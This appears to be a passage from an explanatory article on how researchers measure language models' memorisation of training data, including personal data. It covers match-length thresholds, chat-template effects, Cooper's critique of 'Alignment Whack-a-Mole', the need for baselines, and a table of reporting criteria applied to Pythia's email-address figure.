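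One example is convincing evidence of memorisation even without a control. Given the first half of a file hash, VaultGemma produced the second half, 20 random-looking characters that nobody could work out from the first half. The model must have memorised the hash, though nothing suggests that it is sensitive.

The researchers also tried 200 prompts that asked for the contact details of people with common first names. In two cases, a web search confirmed that the output contained real personal information. They acknowledge that these matches don't show that the model memorised the information.

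Prompt format can also distort comparisons between older and newer models. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) found that a chat template substantially lowered measured memorisation for every model and prompt length tested. The template inserts a marker between the prefix and its continuation to open the assistant's turn, so the model no longer sees the text as it appeared in training. If a tester prompts Pythia with plain text and a newer model through a chat template, the newer model may seem to memorise less just because of the template.

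### How long a match has to be

Other claims overstate memorisation by counting very short matches. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) criticises the paper *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reports that fine-tuned commercial models can reproduce up to 85–90% of a book.

That paper divided each book into excerpts, gave the model a detailed summary of each one and generated 100 outputs per summary. It then marked every word of the book that was part of a match of at least five words with any output. Cooper objects that five words can match by chance, especially when the summary supplies most of them. If a summary mentions Tamsin, a key and a tool shed, a model may well write "the key to the tool shed" without having been trained on the book. The paper excluded five-word phrases that also appeared in the prompt, but this doesn't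 catch phrases the model made by rearranging the prompt's words.

The paper's results support the objection. In 24 of its 243 combinations of book and model, between 20% and 51% of the book counted as memorised, although no output contained a match of more than 20 words with its own excerpt. In one control experiment, a model fine-tuned on synthetic stories still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*. The researchers didn't test books published after the models were trained, which would have shown how many matches to expect by chance. Cooper accepts that the much longer matches in the paper, one of them about 460 words, are real evidence of memorisation.

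Cooper gives 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as the field's usual minimum length for a match. Short matches are weak evidence of memorisation. Barmina and colleagues found that 826 of 2,000 everyday English sentences written by volunteers already appeared word for word in OLMo 3's training data. A model could easily write such a sentence without having memorised any particular document.

The 32-token test falls below this minimum, and an email address or phone number on its own would almost never reach it. A strict length rule would exclude most of the personal data the detectors find. Length matters because long prose is hard to produce by chance, but so are some short strings. Ten random digits that appear nowhere in the prompt are better evidence of memorisation than 50 tokens of a number series. Cooper accepts that short matches can in principle support a claim, if researchers calibrate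 them against text the model can't have trained on.

### What a sound report would state

The table lists the criteria readers need to judge a claim about memorised personal data, and applies those criteria to the 19.6% figure for email addresses in Pythia.

| Item | What to state | The 19.6% figure |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The model, prompt, decoding method and required match | Pythia 6.9B, up to 80 tokens of preceding text, greedy decoding, the whole address |
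| Denominator | What the researchers tested and how they chose it | 214 addresses from five kinds of source in the Pile, unweighted |
| Duplicates | Copies of the personal detail as well as of the whole string | Not reported |
| Baseline | The success rate on similar details that the model can't have trained on | Not reported |
| Cue | How much of the answer the prompt contained | Not reported |
| Detector precision and hand check | The share of detections that were correct, and who checked them | About 77% precision across the Pile; the researchers checked all 214 by hand |

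The baseline takes the most work. It matters because Tiwari and colleagues found that 55% to 90% of the strings that the largest LLaMA and OPT models seemed to have memorised were also fairly likely after unrelated prompts. Perfectly matched controls don't always exist, and Cooper and colleagues accept looser ones if researchers describe them and qualify the claim. New documents can also quote old ones. In Cooper and colleagues' Wikipedia test, the model completed only one supposedly unseen 50-token passage, which turned out to contain text from its training data. Controls that overlap with the training data make the test stricter, so they are less worrying than controls that are too hard to guess.

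For Pythia's email addresses, a suitable baseline would be addresses first published after the Pile, with similar formats and cue scores. The duplicate counts and cue scores are easier to add, because Subramani and colleagues could calculate them from the 214 addresses, their prompts and a search of the Pile, without running the model again.
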